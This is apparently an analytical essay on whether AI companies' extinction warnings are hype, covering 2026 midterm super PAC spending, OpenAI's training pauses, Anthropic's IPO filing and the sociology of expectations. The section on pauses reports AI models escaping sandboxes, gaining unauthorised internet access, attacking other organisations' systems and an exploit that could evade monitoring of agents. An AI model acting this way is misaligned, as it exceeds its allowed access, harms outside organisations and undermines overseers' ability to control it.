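By 2026 people from the two companies were funding opposing election campaigns through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) traced the donors in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company financed Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. Amodei gave $1 million to its rival, Public First. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, though such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigns.

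Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the group's aim as blocking state AI laws and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First wants stricter regulation. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (UA.News), citing CNBC, reported that a committee in the Leading the Future network spent $8.3 million against him and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. He lost his primary in June with 35 percent of the vote to the winner's 39.

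After the November elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Leading the Future's total at $54 million or more, and Public First's at more than $63 million by its own count. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, as did 10 of the 17 Public First backed. But Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats, so it is hard to tell from these numbers which network had more influence.

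The general interests of AI companies don't easily explain this spending. Altman and Amodei both signed the extinction statement and sell similar products, yet money from the president of Altman's company helped fight the rules that Amodei's money helped promote. The donations are personal, so they don't prove what either company wants. Anthropic may profit from regulation, and OpenAI may not, because Anthropic has built its reputation on safety. But an analyst who thinks of this explanation only after seeing the donations is doing what Steve Woolgar complained about.

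Brockman and his wife had already given Leading the Future $25 million. He planned to give the same amount again, but NDTV Profit reports that he backed out after massive protests from OpenAI employees over the Bores race. If warnings help a company recruit people who take the danger seriously, those people can later oppose the company when it disappoints them.

Public opinion also gives little support to the claim that warnings improve a company's image. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all". Neither the survey nor Claypool's remark separates the effect of extinction warnings from the effects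 of data centres, lost jobs and the year's AI hacking incidents.

### Pauses, a shelved model and a promise to slow down

Companies can issue warnings without sacrificing much, so critics reasonably ask whether they ever give anything up. OpenAI did in 2026, when it paused frontier training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own risk framework.

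OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, after improving its security. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow its releases.

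These decisions count against the view that OpenAI's talk of danger is only marketing, because a company in a close race loses something by pausing. But they are weaker evidence of sincere concern than they seem. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so it had ordinary legal, commercial and regulatory reasons to stop. The September pause was also short. And critics can argue that withholding a model is good publicity, as they did when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

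Publicity is a less convincing explanation of what OpenAI had to admit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026) reports that the company informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An executive advertising powerful products might welcome some of these stories, but probably not those where the company fails to control its products.

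All of this concerned hacking. A company could pause because it feared another break-in and still think extinction far-fetched, so the pauses are better evidence of whether OpenAI takes loss of control seriously than of whether it believes its most extreme warnings.

A company gives up less by endorsing a call for everyone to slow down, such as the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, since it needn't act until its rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't otherwise slow its frontier development unless the rest of the industry does. A company out for profit would insist on this condition, but so would a sincere one that thought stopping alone would hand the lead to somebody more reckless. To tell them apart, one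 would need to see a company slow down at a visible loss to itself, without a recent accident, while its competitors carried on.

### Selling shares in a dangerous technology

If doomsaying is great marketing, as Ryan Calo claims, a company would use it on investors. Anthropic's share sale in the autumn of 2026 is a good test, because a company makes its case to investors in its prospectus.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that careless development or use of advanced AI could bring "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. More than 90 of the filing's 400 pages cover risks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also presented itself as taking a "different approach from that of a typical company". A reader could take these statements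 together as a pitch to back the careful firm because the technology is dangerous.

However, American securities law requires companies to disclose the risks they face, and their lawyers tend to list everything. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, thought Anthropic had played it down. He found only a brief mention of existential risk in the document, in which Anthropic wanted to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". If Anthropic's managers had considered extinction a selling point, they would probably have written more about it there.

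CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any IPO before it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter. Investors therefore had an obvious reason to buy shares that had nothing to do with extinction, since businesses were paying a lot for software that writes code and does office work. Investors have also rewarded companies whose leaders dismiss the danger. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work", and Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

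Anthropic's public positions also have drawbacks for the company. Its prospectus told investors that its stance on regulation and safety could bring "political backlash". The Defense Department had already barred it as a supplier, though for refusing to lift restrictions on military use of its models, not for warning about extinction. An image of power can also attract regulators as well as customers. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that a company which builds something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest.

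On the day trading began, Amodei again mentioned the possibility of losing control over powerful systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", whatever the business or political pressure. He had made a similar promise in an earlier statement on American AI leadership, writing of "risks we will not take, even if they would make money" just after announcing that annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. Such promises require no immediate sacrifice, but they give critics something definite to check later. Because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote, they can't easily blame other shareholders if they break these promises.

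### Warnings older than the companies

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the boldest version of the interest account, which holds that extinction warnings are a Big Tech scheme. He reasoned that if the warnings served the industry, most of its leaders would repeat them, so he collected what they had said. Among the current heads of the largest technology companies, only Elon Musk had stated outright that AI could end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos thought them overhyped, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. The warnings came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's subsidiary DeepMind, which are smaller and more specialised.

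One of Lovely's examples bears on whether executives can foresee a warning's effects. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. So at least one company head expected the warnings to hurt his business.

Lovely also compared what people said before and after they had a company to protect. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when his company had large investors and regulators were paying attention, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." If warning of extinction were profitable, we would expect him to have done it more as the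 stakes grew.

A sceptic could answer that Altman said whatever helped him at the time. OpenAI began as a nonprofit devoted to safe AI, and talk of danger helped it attract researchers and donors, such as Musk, who worried about AI. Once it had customers, optimism served it better. This is possible, and the date of the blog post doesn't rule it out, because Altman may already have been planning OpenAI when he wrote it. Step four therefore needs a time when the speaker had not yet gained and could not have expected to.

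Other people meet that condition better, because corporate profit can't explain why they came to hold the view. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, decades before chatbots were sold commercially. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligence for years before OpenAI existed.

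Commercial interest might still explain why the view became famous. Companies can amplify a warning that other people invented in good faith, and investors can favour founders whose sincere beliefs happen to make their products sound important. Lovely's evidence is strong against an industry-wide scheme but weaker against selective amplification by a few firms. He also cites an unnamed employee's assurance that the founders' concern is usually genuine, but that employee has reason to think well of them.

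### Counting the money on every side

Researchers, as well as AI companies, have something to gain from extinction warnings. The German Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* claims that concern about extinction "did not arise organically", and that billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried put hundreds of millions of dollars into organisations that study the risk. A researcher who depends on this funding would lose money and standing if the danger turned out to be small.

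The donors also have a financial interest in AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part in it, so both have owned shares in a company whose value depends on AI's progress. But Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded Tallinn of the risk in 2009, long before Anthropic existed. His money can help explain how many people now work on the risk, but it doesn't explain why he believes in it.

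AI ethics has depended on industry money too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science faculty at four leading universities, including people who had published on the ethics of AI. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The Abdallas worried that this would make academics less critical of the industry. The figures are several years old and the funding may have changed, but they make it difficult to treat one research community as bought and the other as independent.

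Investors can profit from dismissing the risk. When Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, it managed $42 billion, much of it invested in companies that might have to follow new rules, or whose customers might. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the firm's two founders gave Leading the Future $12.5 million each in 2025. That is 25 times Amodei's reported gift to the other side, though the comparison leaves out what Anthropic gave. The founders' incentive to call the warnings overblown is at least as clear as any company's incentive to issue them.

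Critics of the warnings mostly gain attention, in the form of interviews, invitations and book contracts, which is harder to express in dollars. There is also some money. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, and Emily Bender co-wrote a popular book, *The AI Con*, in 2025. But Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, like Turing and Good, held their view before they could have gained from it. They were already criticising large language models when they worked at Google, and they lost their jobs over it.

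## Tracing how a prediction gathers money and allies

No government responded to Alan Turing's 1951 warning about machines. In 2023 many people gave similar warnings, and that November ministers and company heads met at a summit to discuss them. The sociology of expectations studies how a claim about a technology's future attracts money and allies, and what people then have to do because others have accepted it. Sociologists developed its methods mostly by studying promises of cures and better machines, but the methods also suit warnings.

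### How a promise becomes a requirement

The field's central idea, from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993), is that people turn promises into requirements. Someone first claims, usually in vague terms, that a technology could do something valuable. If enough people agree, they come to think it should be developed, because it seems wasteful not to develop something both possible and useful. Policymakers and managers put it on their agendas, specify what it must do and divide up the work. The researchers get a "protected space", which is enough money and time that early failures don't end the project. In return they owe their sponsors results, which support another, more specific promise. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, adds that the results can fall far short of the original promise, as long as they convince sponsors to fund another round.

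One of van Lente's cases is membrane technology, which he and his supervisor, Arie Rip, also described in a 1998 article. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Engineers used membranes for different jobs, such as desalinating seawater, cleaning the blood of kidney patients and separating gases. Then researchers began to talk about "membrane technology" as a single field that would let industry separate substances cheaply and with little energy. In the 1980s governments were looking for technologies of strategic importance, and the Dutch government set up a national research programme on membranes. To get money from such a programme, a chemist had to present her work as membrane technology and explain how it served the programme's goals. Companies had reason to join in, if only to avoid missing what their rivals were developing. Membrane technology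 now had budgets, meetings and specialists who depended on it, although researchers had yet to deliver much of what they had promised.

Competition adds to the pressure. Van Lente also studied the race for high-definition television, in which European companies and governments developed their own standard to avoid depending on Japan's. Someone can take part in such a race without believing the promise, as long as they think their rivals believe it.

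Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, describes the result as a network of obligations binding innovators, investors, consumers and regulators together. He uses van Lente's work to explain why such networks can collapse abruptly. As doubts grow, advocates must defend the technology more and more strongly to keep their allies, until the effort becomes too great.

Predictions don't always gather money and allies. Parandian, Rip and te Kulve (2012), in *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, found that open-ended promises influence policymakers but can delay the technology itself. In the two fields they studied, nanotechnology for electronics and for drug delivery, nobody had specified what customers would eventually want, so companies were reluctant to invest in anything definite and waited for one another. Audétat points to the reverse problem, that some technologies keep their funding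 although they never deliver, as if their advocates could put off delivering forever.

### The pig organs that were just around the corner

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, asked their colleagues to look at the future instead of into it. A sociologist doing this would ask who predicts that surgeons will transplant pig organs into people, whom they tell, and what they get others to do by saying so, rather than try to forecast whether it will happen.

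They studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of pig organs into people, using documents going back two decades or more, in-depth interviews with researchers, surgeons and policymakers, and focus groups with members of the public. They asked the interviewees to recall what people had once expected and to compare it with newer technologies.

In the early 1990s, researchers hoped to stop the human immune system from rejecting pig tissue by giving pigs some human genes. A leading British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996, and one regulator remembered that whole-organ transplants "did seem to be just round the corner". People acted on this expectation before anyone had a working transplant. The regulator recalled that the official committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone was thinking about whole organs, not cells for treating the brain. Scientists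 carried out some of the most severe primate experiments that British law permitted and justified the animals' suffering by the expected benefit to patients. Kidney patients' associations pressed for the research to go ahead.

Then the researchers ran into further immune problems. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as leaks revealed that negative findings had stayed hidden. Most of the harm fell on people other than those who had made the promises. Entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price years before anyone knows whether a treatment works, while investors and patients are still involved when it fails. A woman in a discussion group for people with Parkinson's disease said of medical breakthroughs, "You hear about it and then it's gone."

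Almost everyone Brown and Michael interviewed told this story of early promise and later disappointment, but they drew different lessons from it. A kidney surgeon thought that stem cells would meet fewer obstacles, since putting a pig's kidney into a human being was "an unnatural thing to do". A biotechnologist expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles, because scientists in every new field have to exaggerate to get money. Brown and Michael point out that both were doing more than commenting. The surgeon's remark helps stem cell researchers find allies, and the biotechnologist's makes it harder for them. Someone who brings up past disappointments with AI is also taking part in the current dispute over who gets money and attention.

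Brown and van Lente, with two co-authors, drew this research together in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). It treats expectations as pictures of the future that people make in the present, and as both a product of research and a cause of it. Expectations also help people with little else in common to coordinate. A minister, an investor and a laboratory head can all plan around the same future without agreeing on why they want it.

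### Who is surest

Donald MacKenzie, who had explained Pearson's coefficient by reference to eugenics, later studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. He found that people's certainty about the missiles' accuracy depended on their distance from the work. The engineers who built and tested the systems knew how much could go wrong and had doubts. Officials who relied on the missiles but hadn't built them were much more confident. Outsiders also had doubts, especially those committed to a rival weapon such as the bomber. Plotted against distance from the work, uncertainty starts high, dips for the officials and rises again for outsiders. MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

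Brown and Michael found a similar pattern in xenotransplantation, with two qualifications. First, the same person can be inside the trough or outside it, because scientists who are also entrepreneurs may voice doubts in the laboratory and great confidence in front of investors. Second, the trough changed over time. As xenotransplantation ran into trouble, its users lost confidence too, and fewer and fewer people remained certain.

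For AI, one would expect engineers who train language models to be less sure about them than the investors and officials who rely on their work. Deciding who is close to the knowledge behind an extinction warning is harder. An engineer at OpenAI knows how training runs fail, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has seen how one behaves. The people who developed the argument are closest to it, and they disagree about how certain it is. Joseph Carlsmith put the probability of disaster far below certainty, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, treats disaster as nearly certain unless governments intervene. The trough therefore gives analysts a good reason to ask how a speaker knows something, but they shouldn't use it to rank the two sides in this dispute.

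### Following a warning

Warnings and promises both make claims about the future that call for action now. Promisers usually ask others to protect a technology while it develops. Warners ask for rules, oversight or a pause to protect people from it. They may also ask for money to study the danger, which gives safety researchers a protected space of their own. One statement can both promise and warn, as when an investor hears a speech as describing a powerful product and a legislator hears it as describing a threat. Brown observes that talk of risk and opportunity inflate each other, since a technology with enormous potential could also do enormous harm.

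To trace a warning, an analyst would do the following:

1. Collect dated statements about the danger, including those that dismiss it.
2. Record who made each statement and to what audience.
3. Follow what others then had to do, such as fund research, write a law or explain why they hadn't.
4. Compare the futures people described with what happened, using their original words, because people tend to adjust their memories to the outcome.

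British policy in 2023 shows why the dates matter. On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt safe AI. The 22-word extinction statement cannot have prompted this funding, because the Center for AI Safety released it five weeks later. The pause letter had appeared in March and could have had some influence, but budgets usually take longer than a month to settle. The extinction statement is more likely to have influenced the summit, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in early June, a week after the statement. However, he had already discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May.

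At the summit in November, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its staff now had work to deliver, which required methods for testing models and access to the models. A company that refused access would have to explain why. The government has since renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, and it works on misuse and the resilience of society as well as on loss of control. This development is typical of van Lente's cycle, in which a vague expectation becomes a list of tasks and gains new supporters.

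The extinction statement is about as open-ended as the promises of nanotechnology. Sam Altman could sign it without committing to any specific action, and his company later opposed SB 1047.

An analyst should also consider whether outside events explain a change better than the statements do. *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) follows a method of turning plant matter into gas through two cycles of excitement and disappointment, starting in the late 1970s. Expectations changed mostly with outside circumstances, and less with technical progress or earlier expectations. In 2023, one such circumstance was OpenAI's recent release of ChatGPT. Officials may have become worried after using it, without reading any open letter.

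### Earlier booms and the people who lived through them

*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) applies this approach to the history of AI, using documents from the booms of 1960–75 and 1980–90 and the quieter years around them. Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019, when governments and investors were deciding how much to support the field.

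The usual history of AI has two "winters", one in the mid-1970s and one in the early 1990s, when investors lost trust after researchers promised too much. Galanos objects that AI is a bundle of technologies, many of which kept developing during the winters. The word "winter" also suggests that these periods return as regularly as the seasons. In Galanos's account, the excitement moved from one group of people to another rather than simply dying away. The field's founders wanted machines that think like people, but their funders wanted industrial and military applications and gradually made the research more practical.

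The specialists complained that hype could harm their work, because it led people to hope for or fear more than the specialists could deliver. But many admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. This is fairly good evidence, since people rarely gain by admitting to exaggeration, but 25 people in one country can't show how common it is.

Galanos also found that few specialists took part in the public debate. Well-known people without technical training did most to present AI as either a solution to everything or the end of humanity. That may have been right for the late 2010s, but it doesn't describe 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement. A critic who uses the older finding to dismiss the newer warnings ignores step two, because the speakers had changed.

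### Why gloomy stories spread

In 2017 a pupil at a Swiss high school told Marc Audétat that his lessons would be useless, because machines would soon be able to do everything. Audétat traces such fears back to a study from September 2013, in which the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations. They concluded that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. A few months later the Huffington Post announced in a headline that 47 percent of all jobs "will be automated by 2034", turning a risk to American jobs into a certainty about jobs everywhere. The number then spread through newspapers, television and social media, and others added their own predictions, up to the loss of 99 percent of all jobs.

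His explanation is that people have only so much attention, while the number of stories competing for it keeps growing. From the late 1990s, scientists and their sponsors tried to win attention by promising bright futures, such as the end of disease and ageing. After some years these promises seemed too good to be true, and a story about "disruption" was more credible and more exciting. According to Audétat, the hype brought in investment despite its gloom and pressed governments to adopt AI strategies so as not to fall behind, and big technology companies contributed most to it. A forecast of mass unemployment also implies to employers that the machines will work.

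This is plausible, but Audétat doesn't measure how the stories spread. He contrasts the Oxford study with a more balanced Pew Research Center study that had almost no effect on the media. But he acknowledges that the Pew study also lacked a striking number, so the comparison can't show whether the Oxford study's gloom or its 47 percent figure attracted readers. Separating the two would require comparing gloomy and cheerful forecasts that are equally precise.

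Audétat also claims that the excitement ended almost overnight in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. His evidence that commentators were calmer afterwards includes a McKinsey study from December 2017, which predates both events. The journal accepted his article on 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the excitement soon returned on a larger scale.

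### Three manifestos

Sociotechnical imaginaries are broader than single promises because they include an idea of how society should work. Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar at Harvard, reserves the term for visions of desirable futures that are "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed". *The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, compares one text from each group: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and DAIR's research philosophy.

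MIRI expects a superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments jointly halt or strictly control its development. Andreessen expects markets and technology to solve every material problem if regulators don't interfere. DAIR wants the communities that technology affects to help design it and be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three share a kind of determinism, since each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy. They find similar assumptions in the AI policies of several governments and recommend that regulators monitor what AI systems do and adjust the rules as they learn.

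"Determinism" seems too strong a word for this. A doctor isn't a fatalist for saying that an infection will kill a patient who doesn't take antibiotics. Most calls for action, manifestos included, predict something bad if nobody acts, so the shared pattern may come from the kind of text Oldenburg and Papyshev chose. The real disagreement is over whether there are other remedies, and settling it requires examining them.

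Three texts are also a very small sample. Jasanoff's definition requires a collectively held vision of a desirable future. One document can't establish that people share a vision, and nobody in this comparison considers extinction desirable. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot, say they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. They also cite a larger study, in which Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI law. A sample like that can show which groups told legislators what, but not whom the legislators listened to.

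### No verdict on the future

The sociologists who founded this field chose not to make predictions. Analysts can therefore use their method while a dispute is still open, but they could identify every ally and all the money that a warning attracted and still not know whether the danger is real.

Brown and Michael warn that it is circular to argue that AI will disappoint on the grounds that excitement is typical of young technologies and young technologies usually disappoint. People often judge how young a technology is by how excited others are about it, so the excitement can't then serve as independent evidence of what will happen next.

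The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion. The Expectations Network, which researchers in the field set up in 2002, says that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". That may be true, but sociologists who want to study disappointment will pick disappointing technologies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic lists 70 technologies that people promoted loudly and that then failed. This list fills only one of the four cells in the table needed to test whether loud promotion predicts failure. If another 30 loudly promoted technologies succeeded, and 70 out of 100 quietly developed ones also failed, then the failure rate is the same for both groups. Yule's Q, the coefficient he applied to smallpox, is therefore 0, and loud promotion does not predict failure.

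The result also depends on when the analyst checks. In 2003 xenotransplantation was a standard example of a broken promise. In January 2022 surgeons in Baltimore gave a patient a heart from a genetically modified pig, and he survived for two months. American regulators have since allowed clinical trials of pig kidneys. The promise of trials in 1996 still failed, but a critic who had concluded that the idea was hopeless would have judged too soon.

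The comparison should also include sceptical predictions, which can prove less accurate than speculative ones. Audétat recounts that H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but said in an interview ten years later that it might take centuries to get any technology out of atomic science.

The record is even more lopsided for extinction warnings. No analyst will ever find one that came true, because nobody would be left to look for it. Every past warning of human extinction has therefore either failed or not yet come due, and this would be so whether such warnings were usually foolish or usually sound. An analyst can learn more from the smaller predictions people make along the way, such as that AI agents will break out of their test environments or that companies will be able to prevent it, because people will still be around to record whether those come true.

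## Deciding whether a warning is hype

When critics call an extinction warning hype, some mean that it exaggerates the danger, some that it gets too much attention, and some that people promote it for gain. Each charge needs its own evidence. A critic who has measured only how much attention a warning gets can't conclude that it exaggerates the danger without also finding out how large the danger is.

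### Exaggeration, attention and strategy

In everyday speech, hype mostly means claims that go beyond the evidence. To show that a warning is hype, a critic needs their own estimate of the risk. Suppose a researcher says that AI has a 50 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity. If the evidence supports 5 percent, which was Joseph Carlsmith's first estimate, she is exaggerating tenfold. If it supports 60 percent, she is understating the danger. The 22-word extinction statement is even harder to judge because it gives no probability. It only places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so a critic would have to compare all three.

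Media researchers more often use "hype" to mean a surge of attention. The Dutch media scholar Peter Vasterman studied news waves, in which journalists look for more stories on a subject because other journalists are covering it. Bareis notes in *Ask Me Anything!*, a preprint on the excitement over chatbots, that Vasterman wanted to keep exaggeration and distortion out of the definition. A researcher can then find a surge by counting articles or posts, without deciding who is right. The danger may be real, as it was when coverage of the coronavirus surged in early 2020. The University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026) describes a study of another surge, in which Anna Brattström and Hassan Hamadi analysed 200,000 posts on X from the five months after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that the hype had also been a way for the public to learn about the technology.

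Other scholars, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves and Jascha Bareis, define hype as a deliberate project that steers people's imagination towards futures that often benefit elites, according to Human-IST's *How can society establish hype literacy?* (2025). To show that a warning is hype in this sense, an analyst needs evidence of what its promoters intended, and even then the warning could be true.

Many definitions mix these meanings. The communication scholar Devon Powers defined hype in 2012 as a state of anticipation that comes from circulating promotion and ends in "a crisis of value". *Will the bubble burst?* (Michalec, 2025) lists promotion, exaggerated claims, collective frenzy, leadership and strong emotion. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), the published version of the chatbot study, builds on Powers and defines hype as a social dynamic in which people stage and circulate an attractive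 future that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible".

Bareis's definition is difficult to apply to extinction warnings. He writes that categories such as evidence and plausibility don't capture hype, because the people who drive it ignore them. But his definition includes the word "implausible", which he added after the preprint, so anyone who uses the definition has to judge plausibility. It also requires an attractive future, which extinction isn't, so a warning would fit only if people heard it as an advertisement for powerful AI.

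### How one study found hype in the open letters

Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He coded them for metaphors, stories and appeals to emotion. He found four recurring elements: companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, journalists focused on the chatbots' uncanny behaviour, the press portrayed technology giants as fighting a battle, and prominent figures promised either salvation or apocalypse.

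He says the frenzy peaked with the pause letter, and that the extinction statement followed it. He may well be right, but he didn't count articles month by month, and he chose his sample to focus on ChatGPT's release and its aftermath. His close reading is better evidence of how people talked about chatbots than of when attention was highest. He also observes that no company paused its AI development in response. That was true of 2023, though OpenAI paused some training in 2026.

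Bareis uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to describe the people who drive hype, whom he calls hypers. Unlike a liar, who knows the truth and hides it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Some company heads may talk about AI like this. But Bareis's list of figures also includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and calling them bullshitters would require evidence that they don't care whether they are right. Dramatic language isn't enough, since someone who sincerely expected a catastrophe would use it too.

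### The hype cycle

The best-known picture of hype is a curve that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. Expectations rise quickly after a new technology attracts notice, reach a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb to a plateau as businesses learn what the technology is good for. Every year Gartner's analysts mark where they think various technologies are on the curve.

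In 2006, Arie Rip, who supervised van Lente's work on promises, called the hype cycle a folk theory, a generalisation that people draw from experience and keep using because everyone around them accepts it, without systematic testing. Rip was writing about nanotechnologists, who used such ideas to plan their work. Bareis cites him in the preprint for the criticism that the curve has no empirical basis.

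The curve is also hard to test. Its vertical axis has no unit, and an analyst can't tell a peak from a pause in a longer climb until later. The venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that only a few of the more than 200 technologies on them had followed the curve even roughly, while many others appeared in just one year's chart.

A critic who says that fear of AI has peaked, and so must soon fade, is relying on the folk theory of the hype curve. The fear might fade, but the curve is not evidence that it will. The curve also ends with a technology that works, so if it did apply to AI, AI would become useful and widespread, as most people who warn of extinction also expect.

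### A field that studies hype and wants to counter it

Belsunces Gonçalves and Vassilis Galanos organised a double panel on hype at a science and technology studies conference in 2024. A group of eight researchers, including Bareis, grew out of the panel and called itself Hype Studies. Michalec, another member, announced the group's first conference, planned for Barcelona in September 2025. She hoped that research on hype was not itself at a peak of inflated expectations.

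In 2026 the group was publishing an essay series with the magazine Tech Policy Press and preparing a course for journalists with the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Bareis, Belsunces Gonçalves and Marché Arends, an investigative journalist who works with the group. They argued that hype needs an audience as well as a promoter, and that journalists, politicians and researchers all benefit from it. Bareis added that critics can also add to hype, because attacking a sensational claim draws more attention to it.

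Bareis also hopes to set up a "hype observatory" that would spot new hype early and warn policymakers when expectations have no factual basis. Such an observatory would have to judge whether claims are true. Mapping networks of speakers and counting headlines would show which claims were spreading, but the observatory would need engineers, economists and forecasters to find out which were baseless.

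Hendrix pressed the group on how hype studies keeps up with real advances in the technology. Bareis replied that one should first ask what problem AI is supposed to solve, and Arends said one should ask how it harms the workers who train it. These are good questions about whether AI is worth having, but they don't help anyone decide whether a particular prediction about its abilities is exaggerated. Arends called the idea that AGI is real an especially harmful narrative, but the group gave no way to test whether she was wrong.

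Critics of hype can exaggerate too. Belsunces Gonçalves told Hendrix that almost half of American GDP in 2025 depended on or was related to AI. He probably meant half of GDP growth, since half of GDP would be about $15 trillion. This was a slip in a live conversation, but a reader has to know roughly what the true figure is to recognise it.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 Medium post *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. He meant criticism that accepts a promoter's exaggerated claims and turns them into dangers. Horning recounts one of Vinsel's examples in *The postman always rings twice*, the fear that social media companies control people's minds with targeted advertising. The companies make much the same claim to advertisers, and Vinsel doubted that the advertising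 works that well. He thought researchers fall into criti-hype partly because they can get funding to study the speculative risks of new technologies.

Vinsel argued from examples, which show that a critic can unwittingly repeat a sales pitch, but not that most alarming criticism does so. He didn't sample critics to find out how common this is, or measure whether such criticism brings the promoters any money.

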